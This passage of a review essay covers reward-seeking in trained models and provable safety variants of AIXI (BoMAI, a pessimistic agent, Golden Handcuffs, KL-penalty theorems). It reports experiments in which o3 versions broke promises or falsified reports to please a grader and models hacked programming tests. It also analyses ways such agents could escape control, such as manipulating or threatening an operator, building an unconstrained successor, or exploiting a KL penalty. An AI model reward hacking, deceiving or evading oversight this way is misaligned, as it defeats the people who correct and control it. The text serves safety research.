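The odds of a broken promise differed between the two conditions by a factor of about 2 for the early version and 68 for the late one. The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any of the documents as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it honest, even though leadership in that condition wanted the task done. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

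Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack programming tests. On one of the style choices, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned. At least in the first model, training on particular exploits seems to have produced a broader tendency to follow the grader.

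These results are hard to explain if the model pursues a fixed correlate of reward. A model that only valued working code, or used double quotation marks out of habit, would have no reason to change its style when its beliefs about the grader changed. The late version of o3 also gave up the task in most cases when it believed that the grader preferred honesty, which comes closer to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser than ordinary reward hacking does. However, it didn't try to alter the grader. Turner would consider his prediction wrong only if a system tried to influence the reward signal itself and chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks after standard training.

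A more general habit could still explain the results. The model may have learned to look for signs of what a grader wants and to comply, without caring about reward. One participant in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* similarly argues that Claude Opus is "obeying an overpowering urge", because it is almost impossible to get the model to act on observations that would matter to it if it were trying to satisfy a user or fool a judge. A reply cites the experiment by Højmark and colleagues as evidence that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The two observations are compatible, since they concern different models, and a single model may pursue approval in one context and follow a rigid habit in another. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given type of task.

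Their method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect another goal, because both behave the same way as long as a grader is present. It's unclear how far the result extends, since it comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and from versions of o3 that had received no safety training. The extra training on documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably. If it found no reward-seeking in a new model, they couldn't be sure whether the model lacked the tendency or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

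## Safety guarantees proved for variants of AIXI

Nobody knows yet how far trained systems pursue reward, but AIXI pursues it by definition, and its incentives to tamper follow from that definition. Theorists can therefore change one part of the definition and prove what the change does. Since 2019, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and others have in this way designed variants of AIXI that provably lack some of its dangerous incentives. Their proofs rely on assumptions that no real system meets exactly, though engineers could approximate some of them.

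### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The interaction is divided into episodes, and BoMAI maximises only the rewards of the current one. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the door unlocks only after the computer has entered a reward of 0 for every remaining step of the episode.

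BoMAI can affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and by then its rewards for the episode are final. Suppose an episode has ten steps and useful answers earn 0.6 each, or 6 in total. If BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after step four and seize power on its behalf, it earns only 2.4. Controlling the world would not increase that total, whereas AIXI would also count the rewards from every later year.

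This reasoning protects people only if BoMAI believes it. As with the box and the camera in Cohen's later argument, BoMAI can't tell from past rewards whether its reward is the number the operator types or the number in a certain memory cell. If it is the number in the cell, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the cell.

Cohen and colleagues use the prior to address this. Each of BoMAI's world-models has unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during an episode, and its prior weight is proportional to b^ℓ, with b between 0 and 1. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to simulate the outside world during the episode, which should take extra memory. With b = ½, a model that needs 30 extra cells starts with about a billionth of the weight of a model that doesn't need them.

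They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. Their theorem is

lim_{b→0} P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) = 1

"Asymptotically unambitious" means that, with a severe enough memory penalty, BoMAI will very probably at some point stop treating power in the outside world as useful, and never start again. The theorem doesn't specify when this will happen or how severe the penalty must be. Only an informal argument covers the period before then. The argument is that long before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, it will learn that an open door ends its rewards.

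BoMAI also has a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from watching. The mentor's episodes become rare, and BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true environment. The evidence for this is thin. Memory use rose with environment size among the better agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, but those agents weren't modelling a room and the world around it. Even if the assumption holds, BoMAI is rewarded for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. It could also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator can defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving, but this works only if he can tell which of his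 later actions BoMAI has influenced.

### Planning for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) keeps the long horizon and does not require the room, but changes how the agent handles uncertainty. The agent ranks its world-models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight reaches a share β of the total. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result across these models.

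Suppose three models have weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and β is 0.95, so the cleaning robot keeps the first two. Moving a cupboard to clean behind it earns 0.9 in the first and third models and 0 in the second, where the cupboard falls over. Cleaning around it earns 0.6 in all three. AIXI would move the cupboard because doing so earns 0.84 on average, but the pessimistic robot cleans around it.

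A mentor takes over when the agent thinks the mentor might do much better, or when every option has a worst case of zero. Over time the agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that the agent's models are rich enough to detect. Let μ be the true environment, w(μ) its prior weight, and μ_E a model that matches μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No experience before E can distinguish the two, so μ_E keeps a fixed fraction c_E of μ's weight. If β is high enough, μ_E is always among the models the agent considers, and causing E always has a worst case of zero. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

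1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

Leike and Hutter used almost the same construction to make AIXI stick to an arbitrary policy. Here it makes the agent stick to precedent, and the designers don't have to describe E or even know about it. But w(μ) may be tiny, and then β must be extremely close to 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first for a long time, so that μ gains a lot of weight before the agent takes over.

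### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect from an agent that simply maximises expected reward most of the time. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After long experience, it expects to keep receiving rewards near 1. A new scheme can then add little to its reward and, as far as the agent knows, might reduce it greatly.

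If the agent gives probability q to receiving −L from now on, its expected value, as a discounted average, is at most

q(−L) + (1 − q) = 1 − (L + 1)q

With L = 999 and q = 0.3%, the value is −2. If the worst possible reward were 0, the same q would lower the value only from 1 to 0.997.

A mentor, who may be a person or a trusted AI policy, takes control in two cases. If the agent's best expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor acts for that step. A mentor also takes over for longer stretches at random times, so that the agent can learn from strategies it wouldn't have tried. At step t, such a stretch begins with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts (ln t) / (6(1 − γ)) steps. The table shows what this schedule implies for γ = 0.99.

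| Step | Chance that a stretch begins | Length in steps | Share of time with a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| One billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| One trillion | 0.01% | 460 | 4% |

The mentor's share slowly goes to zero. After a billion steps, which take about 32 years at one step per second, mentors would still be acting a quarter of the time. A developer could choose a faster schedule, but the theorem below is proved for this schedule.

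That theorem compares the agent with its mentors. Let V(τ) be the true value of handing over to mentor τ from the agent's current position, and V(GH) the true value of the agent's own policy. For every ε > 0,

E[number of steps t ≤ T at which max_τ V(τ) − V(GH) ≥ ε] / T^(2/3 + ε) → 0 as T → ∞

The maximum covers the mentors whose chance of selection is at least ε / log T. The number of steps at which some mentor would do noticeably better grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), so their share of all steps approaches zero. Ebtekar and Cohen describe this as regret of order T^(2/3 + ε) against the best mentor. Both values start from the agent's own history, so the theorem doesn't compare the agent with a mentor who had been in charge all along.

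The order of growth also leaves out large constants. Ebtekar and Cohen give an explicit bound on the sum of the squared shortfalls, a sum that can never exceed T. With L = 999, a single mentor, and a true environment whose program is 1,000 bits long, one term of the bound is about 2.8 billion times T^(2/3). The bound is therefore larger than T until T passes 10^28. The agent may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

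The safety theorem covers events that a program can recognise from the history of actions and percepts. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that decides whether E has just happened. There is a constant C such that, if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the optimising part of the agent never triggers E before a mentor has done so.

The proof relies on how many programs the universal prior contains. For any program that fits the agent's experience so far, the prior also contains a version with the added instruction "when E first happens, give a reward of −L forever". This version fits the same experience and is only about K(E) bits longer, so it has at least roughly 2^(−K(E)) times the original's weight. If L is large enough, these modified programs pull the expected value below −1 as soon as E occurs. While the optimiser is in control, its best action has an expected value above −1,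 so that action can't trigger E.

Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the designers need. "The robot leaves the house" may have a fairly short description, given a suitable record of its position, while "the robot does something its owner would deeply regret" may have a very long one. The constant C depends on the universal machine, and the theorem doesn't give its value, so designers couldn't calculate a safe L even if they knew K(E).

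The protection also weakens once E has become familiar. The optimiser can cause the nth occurrence of E only if

n (log₂(n + 1))² > L × 2^(−K(E) − C)

If L is 1,024 times the minimum, only mentors can cause the first 37 occurrences, but the optimiser may cause the 38th. Mentors who occasionally do something slightly dangerous would thus gradually allow the agent to do it too.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several limits. The agent is incomputable. It treats good and bad surprises alike, so it can't reach any simply described result that would be unprecedented and beyond its mentors' abilities. A larger L makes it safer but less useful, and only experiments can show whether an acceptable compromise exists for real tasks. The mentors must never cause the bad event themselves, even though they take over in situations that other policies created. The agent might also build a successor without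 the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers already use a safeguard that looks similar, the KL penalty, hoping it will stop a trained model from doing what no person would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail when the starting model is a Bayesian predictor of trusted people.

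Suppose the owner never leaves the stove on, but an imitator can't rule out that the owner will, and gives it a probability of 0.5%. A robot that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 from the imitator, and the owner's divergence from the imitator is only 0.005. But the robot's divergence from the owner is infinite, because the robot sometimes leaves the stove on. Training an imitator makes the owner's divergence from the imitator small, but this doesn't limit how far a robot close to the imitator can be from the owner.

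The main theorem describes how an agent could exploit this. Suppose some event E happens for the first time. For every program that predicts people's behaviour, there is another that makes the same predictions until E and from then on predicts the actions of a policy that nearly maximises reward. The second program is longer by about

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ(h)) + d bits

Here U is the objective, which has a very short description when it is a sum of rewards, and d is a small constant. The remaining term is the complexity of vξ(h), a number the program needs for its search, where v is the program's target value and ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far. This complexity can stay small because the program can use a slightly different v that makes the product simple.

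The imitator's observations before E fit both programs equally well, so about 2^(−Δ) of its weight stays on predictions of reward-maximising behaviour. After E, an agent can follow that behaviour for the rest of its lifetime with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about Δ bits. If Δ is 50, an average limit of 0.1 bits per token would permit this within 500 tokens.

More training data hardly helps. Data can make an event familiar, but there are always simple events that haven't happened yet, and the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent also doesn't know what will earn reward in a new situation, but it is often easier to recognise success than to predict how a person would have achieved it. For example, a cure for malaria would deserve a high reward even if no person would have found it in the same way.

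Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with reinforcement learning while penalising its distance from Mixtral-8x7B, an open model close to the state of the art. The base model tended not to give simple behaviours very low probability, and the trained agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and consider current systems too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The experiment supports most steps of the argument, but it doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. It also used only one base model, and ordinary language models aren't known to favour short programs as the universal prior does.

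A KL penalty also has a weakness that doesn't depend on Bayesian imitation. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), it doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough. Suppose the starting model gives a nonsensical answer with probability 10^(−12), and the scorer mistakenly gives that answer 1,000 points. Raising its probability to 1% adds 10 points to the expected reward but only about 0.22 to the KL divergence.

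Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). When this imitator is unsure what the person would do, it asks for help instead of spreading probability over everything it can't exclude. This changes the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". In theory this avoids the problem, but exact versions of the imitator are as intractable as full Bayesian imitation, and nobody has tested the proposal on a real system.

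### What the proofs take for granted

The KL theorem is a warning that may not apply to real models if they differ from the Bayesian imitator it assumes. The guarantees for the three agents may not hold if any of their premises fails.

| Premise | Agents that need it | What developers could test or build |
|---|---|---|
| The prior includes the true environment | All three | They can test predictions in new situations, but can't confirm the premise for the real world |
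| The agent updates and plans exactly | All three | They can compare approximations with exact solutions in small environments |
| The range of true rewards is known | Pessimistic agent, Golden Handcuffs | They can clip the rewards, but must also make the system take much lower ones seriously |
| The system maximises the return it is given | All three | They can change what it believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour follows |
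| Mentors never cause the bad event | Pessimistic agent, Golden Handcuffs | They can vet mentors and test them in situations that the agent has created |
| Nothing leaves the room, and modelling the outside takes extra memory | BoMAI | They can build and inspect the room, and measure how much memory models use |

The room and the reward range are the easiest to engineer. Short episodes are already common in training, though a network's goals may extend beyond a single episode.

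Making a system pessimistic is harder. The universal prior contains, from the start, models with terrible rewards, but nothing in particular would lead a neural network that has only received rewards between 0 and 1 to predict −999. Developers would have to add that expectation deliberately. Ebtekar and Cohen mention that Xu and colleagues trained pessimism into neural networks in 2025, though for a different purpose.

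The override in Golden Handcuffs also depends on the agent's estimate of its own prospects. An approximate planner that is overconfident in unfamiliar situations would fail to call the mentor when it needs one. Experiments can check whether the override works for surprises that the testers invent. The theorem is appealing because it also covers surprises nobody thought of, but no finite set of tests can confirm that the override works for all of those.

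### How much access to assume

Safety proposals also differ in how much they assume people can see and change inside an AI system. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Cole Wyeth argues that work based on AIXI assumes about the right amount. This work treats an advanced system as a planner that pursues a goal using a learned predictive model, and the model as nearly a black box. Researchers can read the model's predictions, set the rewards, and choose broad features of the system such as a short horizon or pessimism, but they don't expect to find a separate, clearly identifiable representation of human values inside the model.

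Wyeth thinks other approaches often assume too much or work at too fine a level of detail. Analyses of incentives that use causal diagrams make it natural to assume that we know how the agent represents the world. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how networks change during training, is so fine-grained that researchers may not know which outcome to select for. He thinks AIXI describes pretrained language models fairly accurately, since they output explicit probabilities and their internal workings are still mostly not understood.

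Wyeth concedes that the picture fits less well after reinforcement learning, which produces a policy without an explicit planner whose horizon a designer could set. He hopes that future methods will expose more of this structure, or at least imitate it. Training only on short-term feedback might produce a short horizon, for example, and a detector for unfamiliar inputs might stand in for pessimism.

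One commenter mainly objects that AIXI doesn't capture inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goal it was trained on. AIXI's definition supplies the goal, so a proof about AIXI can't show that a trained system will adopt its goal. Wyeth replies that AIXI can have a similar problem when a bad prior gives it a false theory of its rewards. Another participant points out that researchers first described inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, but doubts that it is likely to be a problem in highly advanced agents.

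These replies show that the framework can describe something like the problem, but they don't supply the missing premise. Wyeth accepts that the framework leads him to think more about controlling systems than about aligning them. He expects statements about AIXI to hold for real systems in the limit at best, so he looks for guarantees that still hold when constant factors change. Golden Handcuffs only partly meets this standard, because an error of ten bits in C changes the required L by a factor of about a thousand.

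The objection also affects the three agents differently. A system that pursued clean floors instead of reward would not be deterred by −L, so neither form of pessimism would restrain it. BoMAI's room would still keep information in until the door opened, but a system with a goal outside the room would have a reason to try to influence the operator before then.
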